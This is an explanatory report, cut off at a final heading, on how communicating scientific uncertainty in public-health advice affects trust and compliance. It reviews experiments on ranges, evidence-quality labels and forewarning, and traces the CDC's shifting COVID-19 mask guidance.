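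Showing the margin of error helped some readers understand the range, but most still got it wrong. About 27% of Norwegians and 28% of Americans who saw it picked the statement that glasses may reduce the chance of COVID-19 a little but might increase it a little, against about 2% of those who did not see it. When the margin appeared alongside plain wording, fewer people answered the main question correctly, because more of them chose "very unsure". Holst and colleagues suggest that a wide range around a tiny effect makes the evidence seem weaker than it is. For a small, uncertain effect, the margin probably belongs in a second layer for readers who want it. It may work better for a large effect, but these trials did not test one.

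Neither wording improved understanding of the evidence on harms, and translation caused some problems. The English control text said that glasses probably do not cause important harms such as a serious fall "due to reduced vision". The Norwegian version mentioned falls but not reduced vision, so the warning made little sense, and Norwegians were about half as likely as Americans to answer the harms question correctly. The standard Norwegian translation of "may reduce" is also closer to "can possibly reduce", which may be why more Norwegians said they were very unsure. An agency that uses a model to translate its advice should have someone check the certainty wording in each language, because the official phrase may be stronger in one language than in another.

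The Americans were online volunteers, and the researchers excluded a quarter of them after randomisation, many for rushing or failing attention checks. COVID-19 rates were also low at the time. People reading urgent advice during a surge might pay more attention, or be more anxious for a clear answer.

The wording also changed what people intended to do. In Norway, three of the versions with explicit certainty wording cut the share who would wear or recommend glasses during a surge by 14 to 19 percentage points. In the United States, the drop was about 21 points when either kind of certainty wording appeared with the margin of error. Adding the margin to certainty wording also made the text seem less trustworthy in Norway, though not clearly in the United States. Readers who understand how weak the evidence is have less reason to wear glasses, so the drop doesn't mean the communication failed.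 But it could be a problem for an agency that badly needs people to act.

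## Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust or compliance

Officials who would rather leave uncertainty out of public advice usually reason like this:

1. People who learn that the evidence is uncertain trust the advice, or the agency behind it, less.
2. People who trust an agency less are less likely to do what it advises.
3. In public health, getting people to follow good advice matters more than giving them an informed choice.

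If admitting uncertainty costs trust or compliance, a drafting assistant should leave out ranges and caveats unless an official asks for them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) quotes Osman and colleagues as critics of openness who argue that the push for transparency about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". It also cites earlier research by Johnson and Slovic, in which uncertainty made an agency seem more honest to some people but also raised doubts about its competence.

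### Ranges and vague sentences

Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. One version gave only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another added a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third gave the estimate without a range but said it was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

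On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop after the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report did not fall after the range, but it fell from 4.55 to 4.19 after the vague sentence.

A later experiment used migration figures, a more divisive subject, with a nationally representative British sample. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in every version, but stating the uncertainty did not affect these people more than anyone else.

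The most realistic test took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same rate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 survey respondents, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the others did. These readers had chosen to take part and already thought well of the statisticians, so they may have been more willing to trust the figure than other readers would be.

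The earlier experiments did not concern health, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested the same question with a COVID-19 statistic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which involved 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and another saw a vague sentence like the one in the earlier experiments.

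The table shows how far each addition changed trust, compared with giving the estimate alone. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

*d* = (average with uncertainty − average without) / standard deviation

By convention, researchers call a *d* of 0.2 small.

| Study and outcome | Range beside the estimate | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, first four experiments: trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
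| The same experiments: trust in the source | −0.03 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries: trust in the number | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| The same study: trust in the source | −0.04 (no clear effect) | −0.09 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.15 means that a randomly chosen person who saw no range will be more trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw one about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For a *d* of −0.55, the figure is about 65%.

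So a range barely lowers trust in the agency, and a vague sentence lowers it a little. But in another COVID-19 experiment, cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw forecast deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. In Kerr and colleagues' own second experiment, with 2,309 British adults, neither a range nor a vague sentence lowered trust in the source, whether the figure described current or forecast deaths.

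The comparison is also a bit skewed against verbal statements of uncertainty, because the vague sentence omits the size of the uncertainty. Readers may be reacting to that missing information rather than to the lack of numbers. These experiments do not show how people react to a sentence that gives a specific reason for the uncertainty, such as "only one small study has tested this".

Kerr and colleagues advise communicators not to replace a numerical range with a general statement that the figure is uncertain. An assistant told to simplify "17% (range between 10% and 34%)" could easily do this by writing "around 17%, although this figure is uncertain". That edit removes the range and replaces the wording that damaged trust least with the wording that damaged it most.

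A less comfortable explanation for why ranges do so little harm is that many readers barely take them in. In Kerr and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw a range rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw no range. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range did not make people think the number was more uncertain. Adding only the word "estimated" did not signal uncertainty.

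An agency can therefore print a range, keep its readers' trust and still leave them overconfident. Explaining the range would probably help: "This could be as few as one in ten or as many as one in three." If readers then trust the *number* somewhat less, that is a sign that the message worked, since an uncertain figure deserves less reliance than a certain one. Officials should worry more about readers losing trust in the source.

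### Expert disagreement

A range tells readers where the answer probably lies. Given a range of 10% to 34%, somebody planning hospital beds can prepare for 34%. Expert disagreement is harder to use, because readers have to decide which expert to believe, usually without the knowledge to judge. They may also suspect that one side is incompetent or has something to gain.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a commentary by two behavioural scientists in the Canadian government, describes an experiment that tested messages about whether red meat causes cancer. Conflicting messages lowered trust in scientists compared with consistent ones. The effect was stronger when researchers or findings disagreed than when one source changed its own guidance.

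*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled the results of 43 articles. Disagreement made readers feel more uncertain (*d* = 0.41) than technical uncertainty, such as a range, did (0.13). Neither significantly changed how credible people found the message or its source. Both made attitudes toward the subject slightly more negative, by 0.12 for disagreement and 0.15 for technical uncertainty, though the latter figure comes from only three studies.

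This evidence gives less support for treating disagreement as a special danger than Gustafson and Rice's 2020 review suggested. Disagreement clearly unsettles readers more than a range does, but experiments differ on whether it also does more to reduce trust in the source.

The most encouraging result in the meta-analysis was for epistemic uncertainty, Guo and colleagues' term for gaps in knowledge and the provisional nature of science. Admitting this kind of uncertainty slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), although the margin of error extended to zero. Across all types of uncertainty, credibility fell slightly for health topics (−0.08) but not for technology or the environment.

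A drafting assistant should state a disagreement as narrowly as its source does. If specialists agree that a vaccine is safe but disagree about when to give the second dose, the draft should say both. Hiding a real dispute is worse and may not persuade readers. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study in which stronger expert consensus raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who distrusted them, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion.

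### What the pooled studies leave open

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) looked only at trust in the source. It pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies individually found none. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws.

That is decent evidence that admitting uncertainty neither reliably ruins an agency's reputation nor reliably improves it. Van der Bles and colleagues also never saw trust rise, nor did Kerr and colleagues.

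But most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator. Of the 28 experiments, 27 used fictitious texts, only six had a government institution as the sender, and almost all measured trust immediately after a single reading, according to *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), a summary of the paper in the trade magazine Reporterzy.info. People's trust in a real health agency comes from years of experience, and one paragraph from an imaginary agency is unlikely to reproduce that.

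The comparison texts were often flawed as well. The magazine reports that in 18 of the 28 experiments, the supposedly certain version already contained a word such as "about" or "maybe". That could hide an effect, because both groups read something uncertain. But readers hardly notice single words like these, and the seven cleaner studies also found no effect, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the null result.

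This meta-analysis does not support the magazine's further conclusion that numbers work better than words, because its exploratory comparison of subgroups found no such differences. The experiments that tested the two formats side by side provide better support for numerical ranges.

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that communicating uncertainty would lower trust among people who already believed what the evidence suggested and raise it among people who did not, and their results supported this. In a vaccine notice, the same caveat might therefore lower trust among supporters and raise it among sceptics.

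Not all experiments with a government messenger are reassuring. In one that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, people in Spain read about a hypothetical outbreak of H7N3 flu and a vaccine, in a message attributed to the head of the health ministry. They trusted the ministry less when the message was uncertain, even when it added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of a health risk. That reassurance is close to "science is always evolving", a stock phrase that a language model could easily supply.

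Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when an agency admits uncertainty repeatedly over months or years. Trust could wear away or build up. An agency that publishes weekly would need to know which, and experiments in which people read a message only once cannot settle it.

### Labels for weak evidence

The experiments with ranges tested direct uncertainty. Advice on a new disease more often involves indirect uncertainty, because the evidence is poor. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, 2022) tested labels for indirect uncertainty in three British experiments between April and July 2020, with 6,489 people in total.

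All participants read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die (8 in 100 in the first experiment). Some also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence. The researchers then asked participants how accurate, reliable and trustworthy they thought the figure was, and whether they and the government should base decisions on it.

In the first experiment, people found the figure less trustworthy when they read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, whether because experts disagreed (*d* = 0.24) or because data were lacking (*d* = 0.28). They were also less inclined to use it (*d* = 0.20 and 0.19, respectively). The reason given for the uncertainty made no clear difference, which is further evidence that disagreement is not always worse than other kinds of uncertainty.

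In the second experiment, a label saying that the quality could be high or low reduced trustworthiness by 0.36 and intended use by 0.33. In the third, a "low" label with no reason given reduced them by 0.31 and 0.28. When the label came with a reason, the drops were somewhat smaller and could have been due to chance, but they were not clearly different from the drops without a reason, so it is uncertain whether giving one softens the effect.

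This evidence supports the claim that admitting uncertainty lowers trust, at least when the evidence being communicated is weak. But the trust was in a statistic, not in an agency, and a sensible reader should rely less on a weak statistic.

In the third experiment, people who read that the evidence was of high quality responded much like people who read nothing about its quality. In the second, mentioning expert agreement slightly raised perceived trustworthiness but not intended use. Readers apparently trust an unlabelled figure roughly as much as they would a well-supported one. An assistant that deletes "the evidence for this is weak" therefore leaves readers with something close to the impression that the evidence is strong.

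### Does trust change what people do?

During the pandemic, people who trusted scientists more were also more willing to keep their distance, wear masks and get vaccinated. Many researchers and officials took this to mean that trust produces compliance. But both could come from something else, such as upbringing or political outlook.

In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025) tested whether trust in science changes what people intend to do, using 5,311 people in Germany. Their first study, in March 2021, found the familiar correlations between trust in scientists and intentions to wash hands (0.34), wear masks (0.49), keep a distance (0.52) and get vaccinated (0.58), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

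They then tried to change trust directly. Participants read ten real statements that well-known scientists had made about COVID-19, and learned after each one whether it had turned out to be correct. One group saw eight correct statements and two incorrect ones, and the other saw the reverse. None of the statements concerned masks, vaccines or other protective measures.

In the first of these experiments, with 1,707 people, the manipulation changed trust, which averaged 5.0 out of 7 in one group and 4.3 in the other. But intentions to keep a distance or wash hands hardly differed, and the more trusting group was slightly less willing to wear a mask or be vaccinated. That unexpected result did not recur in two further experiments, one of which described an imaginary pandemic ten years in the future. Across all three experiments, with 3,761 people in the two groups, Wingen and colleagues found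 no clear effect on any of the four intentions. Trust and intentions were still correlated among people whose trust the researchers had not manipulated.

Trust may still affect behaviour despite these results. The experiments shifted trust for a few minutes, whereas a scandal might lower it for years. They also measured people's intentions rather than their actions. Finally, they concerned trust in scientists in general, and someone can doubt scientists' forecasts but still follow their doctor's advice.

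The argument for omitting uncertainty needs the effects to multiply. If *a* is the change in trust after a message admits uncertainty, and *b* is the change in intentions for each unit of trust, then the effect that passes through trust is roughly

*a* × *b*.

Suppose the whole correlation between trust and vaccination is causal, so that *b* is 0.58. Van der Bles and colleagues' estimates for trust in the source then imply that a vague sentence would change vaccination, through trust, by −0.21 × 0.58, or about −0.12 standard deviations, and that a range would change it by −0.03 × 0.58, or about −0.02. These results are rough because the inputs come from different countries and different kinds of source. Still, a range would barely affect vaccination through trust even under this assumption, which favours the critics of openness, and the German experiments suggest that *b* is much closer to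 zero in the short run.

However, admitting uncertainty can reduce compliance without reducing trust. People may trust an agency, believe it when it says the benefit is doubtful, and decide not to follow its advice. This is the most likely reason that explicit certainty wording made people in the glasses trials less willing to wear glasses. Schneider and colleagues cite their own earlier work on eye protection, where labelling the evidence as low quality reduced people's intention to wear it in one of two studies.

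Guo and colleagues pooled results across many subjects and found that none of the three types of uncertainty significantly affected intentions, though the estimate for disagreement (−0.12) only just missed significance. Compliance is probably most at risk when the main reason to act is a claimed benefit and the draft admits that the benefit is in doubt.

### Informing and persuading

If admitting weak evidence sometimes leads fewer people to follow its advice, an agency has to decide how much that matters. No experiment can settle this, because it depends on what public advice is for.

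The case for persuasion is strongest with infectious disease, because a person who skips a vaccine may infect somebody else. Caveats may also mislead readers. Low-certainty evidence can be a good reason to use a cheap, safe measure, but a hurried reader may take "we are not sure this works" to mean "this does not work". An official who cuts the caveat might then lead more people to the decision they would have made with more time to think.

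One argument for informing readers rather than persuading them is that officials can be wrong. Doctors who urged hormone replacement therapy on their patients in the 1990s were relying on weak evidence. Readers also differ in what they stand to gain or lose, and the agency does not know each reader's circumstances. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes a cancer drug that regulators approved because it improved an indirect measure, with no evidence that it helped patients live longer or better. Patients need to know this when deciding whether the drug is worth its side effects.

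Charlotte Dries, the psychologist who led the 2026 meta-analysis, calls openness about what scientists do not know an ethical responsibility in an Undark interview, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, she argues that society should aim for more trustworthiness rather than more trust, because trusting somebody who does not deserve it does harm. On this view, an agency can be right to include a caveat even if it loses some trust by doing so. Dries also worries that hiding uncertainty may damage trust later if the evidence changes.

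 Much of the conflict between the two aims disappears once a draft separates the strength of the recommendation from the certainty of the evidence. Take an invented notice to schools about a new respiratory virus. A drafting assistant with persuasion as its default might write:

> Open classroom windows for ten minutes every hour. This cuts infections.

With informing as its default, it might write:

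> Open classroom windows for ten minutes every hour. This may cut infections, but only two small studies have tested it, so we are not sure how much it helps. It is free and has few drawbacks in mild weather.

Both versions give equally firm instructions. The longer one also gives a reason to act despite the doubt, which addresses the worry that readers will mistake weak evidence for a reason to do nothing. Gretton and Mastroianni mention a Canadian experiment that slightly supports this approach. When experts disagreed about an invented microbe in tap water, participants trusted the government marginally more if it described a potential risk and recommended precautions.

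The longer notice may still persuade fewer schools, and an official who cares most about how many windows are opened would prefer the shorter one. Someone who favors persuasion can reasonably want the notice to put the action first, keep the caveat brief and leave the details to a linked page. The claim "This cuts infections" is much harder to defend, because it states as fact something that two small studies cannot establish.

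A drafting assistant should include scientific uncertainty by default, partly because an official can delete a caveat and take responsibility for that decision, but may never learn that the source contained one if the draft omits it. The assistant should therefore keep the source's range beside its estimate, say plainly when evidence is weak and why, and leave any cuts to a person.

A phone alert with room for one sentence needs no caveat if it only gives an instruction, such as "Boil your water before drinking it," because it makes no claim about the evidence. If the assistant adds "because the supply is contaminated" before tests have confirmed it, the alert does need a caveat, and "may be contaminated" is only one word longer.

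## Advice that changes

Most trust experiments stop after one message, but health agencies keep publishing, and eventually one has to recommend something it recently advised against. A change like this, where official advice contradicts what the same authority said before, is a reversal. Admitting uncertainty may help an agency when its advice changes, even if it brings no benefit on the day the advice is published.

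### Why advice changes

Reversals have four main causes:

- New evidence: the situation is the same, but the agency learns more about it (or, when a journal withdraws a study, finds that it knew less than it thought).
- Changed circumstances: a new variant, a shortage or a vaccine alters the situation. The old advice may have been right when the agency gave it.
- Changed priorities: the facts are the same, but officials weigh them differently.
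- Correction of a mistake: the old advice went beyond the evidence that the agency had at the time, or against it.

When an agency changes its advice, people can easily confuse a response to new evidence with the correction of a mistake, because the old advice looks wrong in both cases. The difference is what the agency could have known when it gave the old advice. Agencies have a motive to say that new evidence prompted the change when they were correcting a mistake.

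Of the reasons advice changes, a change in priorities is probably the hardest for readers to recognise. In September 2021 the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the British government, declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for all healthy children aged 12 to 15 because it judged the margin of benefit too small "based primarily on a health perspective". A few days later the government authorised the vaccines for them anyway. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* explains that ministers had also considered disrupted schooling and the effect of restrictions on mental health. Many parents must have seen this as a reversal, though strictly it was not, because the committee and the government are separate bodies. A draft that attributed the decision to new evidence would have been false.

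### American mask advice up to April 2020

On 27 February 2020 the CDC tweeted that it did "not currently recommend the use of masks" against the new coronavirus, according to *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic* (Ramjee, Pollack and colleagues, 2023). Two days later Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks "are NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus" and warned in the same sentence that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. The Los Angeles Times reproduces the tweet, which he later deleted, in *A timeline of the CDC's advice on face masks* (2021).

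Readers could fairly ask why nurses needed masks if masks did not work. One possible answer is that nurses spend hours close to infected patients, but the tweet included no explanation.

Officials were open about the shortage. On 24 March the CDC still advised healthy people not to wear masks unless they worked in healthcare or were looking after someone infected, and added, "Facemasks may be in short supply and they should be saved for caregivers." Ramjee and colleagues report that CDC officials thought this position might reduce stockpiling and save hospital-grade masks for health workers. The shortage was a good reason to ask people not to buy masks, whether or not masks worked. Adams also said flatly that masks did not work, and that claim later became a problem.

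The advice reversed on 3 April, when the CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* told people to wear face coverings in public places where it was hard to keep a distance, such as grocery stores and pharmacies. It explained clearly that recent studies had shown that many infected people have no symptoms, and that others can pass on the virus before their symptoms appear. It listed seven studies, two of which came out within the previous eight days. President Trump gave the same reason at the White House, saying that people without symptoms played a bigger part in the spread "than previously understood".

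So new evidence was the stated cause, and it was a real one. But two other causes also seem to have played a part.

One factor was the shortage of medical masks. The CDC recommended coverings that people could make at home, which let the public cover their faces without competing with hospitals for masks. The CDC's page said that surgical masks and N-95 respirators were "critical supplies" for health workers, but it did not say that saving them had been a reason for the earlier advice.

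The other was a mistake that nobody acknowledged. Adams's February tweet had presented a lack of evidence that masks protect the public as evidence that they do not. Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends* quotes his April explanation that the earlier view rested on "the best evidence available at the time". That may justify not recommending masks in February, but it does not justify the emphatic claim that they were "NOT effective".

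The two pieces of advice also conflicted less than they seemed to. In February Adams was talking about whether a mask protects its wearer, while in April the CDC recommended coverings mainly to stop wearers from infecting other people. The CDC could have explained this in one extra sentence, but it left its earlier advice against masks for healthy people off the April page. Someone who read only that page would think the CDC was addressing the subject for the first time.

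The page also described the benefit of cloth face coverings with more certainty than its references justified. Judging by their titles, all seven studies concern infection and transmission, and none tests a face covering. The CDC could reasonably recommend a cheap, low-risk measure on that basis, but it should have said that nobody yet knew how much cloth coverings helped.

### From the first recommendation to the Delta variant

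The CDC then made its advice firmer without reversing it. On 14 July 2020 it published a study of a Missouri hair salon where two infected employees had served 139 clients and apparently infected none of them. The study called masks a "likely contributing factor". Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, was much less cautious. He said the country could get the pandemic under control in one or two months if every American wore a mask.

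A later CDC page explained the basis of the advice better, citing what scientists knew about respiratory droplets and "emerging evidence" that cloth reduces their spray. The agency first called for everyone to wear masks indoors when not at home in December 2020, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *16 of the CDC's most notable pandemic response actions*.

Vaccines changed the circumstances in 2021. In March the CDC said fully vaccinated people could meet in small groups indoors without masks, and in April it relaxed its advice for outdoors. On 13 May it told fully vaccinated people they could go without masks in most places. Cases were falling and the vaccines were highly effective, so the old advice had not been a mistake. Rochelle Walensky, who had replaced Redfield, told vaccinated people they could "start doing the things you have stopped doing because of the pandemic". Neither that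 remark nor the CDC's tweet on the change mentioned that masks might return.

On 27 July, the CDC again advised vaccinated people to wear masks indoors in areas where the virus was surging. This time the agency gave the reason for the change, which was partly a new circumstance, the Delta variant, and partly new evidence that vaccinated people could spread it.

An inattentive drafter could still have misstated the reason for the July advice, which was transmission. The Los Angeles Times reported in the same passage that 5,914 of more than 161 million vaccinated people had been hospitalised or had died with COVID-19. That is less than 0.004%, which suggests that the vaccines were still preventing serious illness. A summary that gave these cases as the reason for the new advice would have made the change look absurd or the vaccines look weak.

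By February 2022, Walensky had started to warn people in advance that the advice on masks could change, a warning that would have been useful nine months earlier. She said she wanted to give people a break from masks when levels were low and then have them "reach for them again if things get worse".

### What the public made of it

Ramjee and colleagues measured the reaction on Twitter. They used software to classify the tone of about 1.1 million American tweets about masks from March to June 2020 and another 321,000 from April to June 2021. The share of negative tweets rose after both the April 2020 recommendation and the May 2021 relaxation, with an immediate jump of 3.4 percentage points in 2021. Words associated with trust became slightly less common after both changes.

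This is fairly weak evidence that the reversals themselves reduced trust in the CDC. Using trust words in a tweet is not the same as trusting the CDC, Twitter users are not typical Americans, and much else happened in April 2020. Tweets about masks in the 2020 period were also more positive on average than other tweets about COVID-19. Ramjee and colleagues cite polls in which trust in the CDC fell from 71% in 2017 to 50% in 2022, but mask advice was only one of many possible reasons.

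Theivendrampillai, Cooper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 55 people between May and December 2020 for *Canadian public perceptions and experiences with information during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Changing guidance frustrated most of them. One remembered hearing that masks did nothing and then, within weeks, "masks, masks and masks", and called it "a total contradiction". Another complained that there had been "no explanation" for the change. Four in five participants had a university degree, so poor education is unlikely to explain their confusion.

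Guidance continued to change without explanation later in the pandemic. *Content Analysis of Official Public Health Communications in Ontario, Canada* found that the province's news releases on mandatory vaccination described changed requirements without mentioning that they had changed.

But the CDC still influenced public opinion after its mask reversals. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) asked Americans who should wear masks indoors. For half of them, the option that matched the CDC's current position began "Following CDC recommendations". In June 2021, when the CDC exempted vaccinated people, this label raised support for that position from about 24% to 30%. In September, after the CDC had changed its advice, the label raised support for everyone wearing masks by 1.5 points, from 68%. More than 30,000 people took part each time, and the effect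 did not differ between Republicans and Democrats.

The effect may have been smaller in September because the July reversal had weakened the CDC's influence, or because most people who could be persuaded already agreed. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they measured opinions about masks, not whether people wore them.

### Experiments that continue after the change

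None of this shows whether a better first message would have helped. To test this, researchers have to randomly vary the first message, then tell everyone that the facts have changed and measure the reaction.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, ran an experiment with 328 British adults in November 2020, before the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was widely known. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. In one version, the representative said, "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective", and promised that it would significantly drive down infections. In the other, the representative said that the vaccine was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the vaccine would "hopefully" drive down infections.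 Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was nearer to 40% effective.

Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard the certain version. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations for both trust and willingness (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56 for each).

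Expressing uncertainty therefore did no harm at first and helped later, even though 40% was outside the range the representative had given. However, the announcements differed in several ways, any of which could have produced the effect. The uncertain one included a range, a reason for it, an admission that some things were unknown, and more modest promises.

A larger experiment isolated the effect of giving a range. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns surveyed 2,165 British adults in December 2020. One group read that a vaccine was 90% effective. A second group also read that the true figure was very likely between 83% and 97%, and a third read the range with an explanation of why nobody could be exact. A parallel set of groups read instead about the rate of serious side effects, where the figure was 2 in 10,000 and the range was 1 to 6. After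 answering some questions about themselves, participants read an update from the manufacturer that put the vaccine at the bad end of the range, with either 83% effectiveness or 6 serious side effects in 10,000.

The range did not reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated at the first stage. The only sign of a drawback was that people rated the vaccine slightly less safe, by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, when the range came with an explanation. That explanation had mentioned that side effects might appear later.

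After the update on effectiveness, people who had seen the range were 0.28 points more willing to be vaccinated, on a seven-point scale, than people who had seen only the 90%. For those who had also read the explanation, the difference was 0.21 points. The first figure overstates the range's effect a little, because that group was already slightly more willing before the update. It is fairer to compare how far each group's willingness fell. Compared with people who had seen only the 90%, willingness fell by 0.12 points less among those who had seen the range alone and by 0.20 points less among those who had also read the explanation. These effects are small. For side effects, the corresponding figures were 0.05 and 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

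The range seems to have worked by changing what people expected. Only 11% of people who had seen just the 90% figure said the update was about what they expected, compared with 30% of those who had seen the range. For side effects, the numbers were 36% and 46%. An increase from 2 to 6 in 10,000 triples the risk, but both numbers are so small that many people were unsurprised even without a range.

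In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a statement that turned out to be wrong altogether, which is closer to what happened with masks. Their 800 participants read that a health authority had found no link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. Depending on the version, the authority expressed no uncertainty, expressed uncertainty without giving a reason, or attributed it to either imprecise data or incomplete tracking of patients. Participants then learned that new data did show a link. Expressing uncertainty at the start reduced the loss of trust, and giving a reason did not appear to do harm.

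Charlotte Dries told Undark that it would be reasonable to think more openness could have prevented some of the distrust during the pandemic, but that her study could not show this because it was online and "very artificial". Its participants were mostly young and educated.

In all three experiments, uncertainty in the first message softened the effect of a later change. But the experiments share a serious weakness, which is that participants saw the change only minutes after the first message, in a story they knew was hypothetical. Somebody who reads mask advice in February may well have forgotten its caveats by April. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite research in which people trusted financial forecasters less after a failed forecast if the forecasters had not acknowledged uncertainty. They also cite a study of geological forecasts that found no such difference.

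### Forewarning and its costs

An agency can forewarn readers that its advice may change, and explain why, instead of describing how uncertain a particular claim is. One British participant quoted in *Post-Pandemic Maternity Care Planning for Vaccination* wished officials had done this with vaccine guidance in pregnancy: "As the pandemic evolves, this advice may change."

In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) first tested whether drawing attention to changes does harm. They gave 300 Canadians and Americans four short passages that stressed either how COVID-19 guidance had changed or how it had stayed the same. People who read about change rated the expertise of public health authorities 0.47 points lower out of 7. Canadians who read about change were also less willing to download a contact tracing app, scoring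 2.41 out of 5 compared with 3.16. Reading about change had no clear effect on willingness to be vaccinated.

In a second study, with 1,399 Americans, some participants first read a 98-word forewarning that science is a process of discovery in which better evidence can replace earlier findings. As part of the forewarning, they were also asked to imagine being a health official who always follows the best evidence and therefore has to change the guidance. The table shows the average ratings.

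| Outcome | Stressed consistency, no forewarning | Stressed consistency, forewarning | Stressed change, no forewarning | Stressed change, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities' trustworthiness (out of 7) | 5.17 | 4.98 | 4.80 | 5.08 |
| Authorities' expertise (out of 7) | 5.30 | 5.01 | 4.91 | 5.09 |
| Intention to be vaccinated (out of 5) | 3.81 | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.87 |

Warning readers that advice might change removed the damage from stressing change. But when the passages stressed consistency, the warning made authorities seem less expert and people reported taking fewer precautions, so warning readers about a change that never comes apparently does harm.

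These averages give a rough idea of when forewarning is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that the advice will change, *g* the gain from forewarning if it does and *c* the cost if it does not. Forewarning helps on average when *qg* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which means when

*q* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

For trustworthiness, *g* is 0.28 and *c* is 0.19, so the chance of a change has to be above about 40%. The threshold is about 62% for expertise and only about 7% for vaccination intentions. These thresholds are too far apart, and based on differences too small, to serve as a rule, but they do suggest that an agency should not put a forewarning on every page. Advice about a virus discovered two months ago probably needs one, unlike advice to wash your hands before cooking.

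The experiment may also overstate how well forewarning works in practice, because the researchers supplied the message and readers might dismiss the same words from an agency as an excuse. But most participants already knew about the changes from real life, so an explanation may still help when it comes late.

A more basic problem is that the message attributes every change in advice to better science. An official who used it to introduce the April 2020 mask advice would have left out the shortage of masks.

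Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, found that the effect of disclosing uncertainty early can depend on what people already favour. They asked 596 Americans how likely they were to sanitise their phones every day. All participants then read that officials did not recommend it. Half also read that this advice rested on a study that had found no benefit but had tested only landline phones. Finally, everyone read that new tests on mobile phones had found a benefit and that officials now recommended daily sanitising.

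Among people who had not been inclined to sanitise their phones, 66.8% of those who had seen the uncertainty were likely to accept the new advice, compared with 55% of those who had not. In the smaller group who already favoured sanitising, the figures were 82.1% for those who had seen the uncertainty and 93.4% for those who had not. The lower acceptance in this group could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions probably was not.

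If *p* is the share of the public who already favour what the agency will later recommend, the overall change in acceptance, in percentage points, is

11.8 × (1 − *p*) − 11.3 × *p*.

This is positive as long as *p* is below about 51%. In the experiment *p* was 26%, so early openness raised acceptance of the new advice by about 6 points overall. Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan apply their result to masks, citing a survey from mid-March 2020 in which 12% of Americans said they wore one. With *p* at 12%, the formula gives a gain of about 9 points. This is a large extrapolation, because the experiment was about clean phones and participants only said what they would do.

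Unlike in the vaccine experiments, openness also had an immediate drawback here, because people who saw the uncertainty were less willing to accept the first recommendation (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.84). This is probably because a landline study is a poor basis for advice about mobile phones, so readers who learn of it have good reason to doubt the advice. In contrast, a range of 83% to 97% still describes a very good vaccine.

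### What to write before a change

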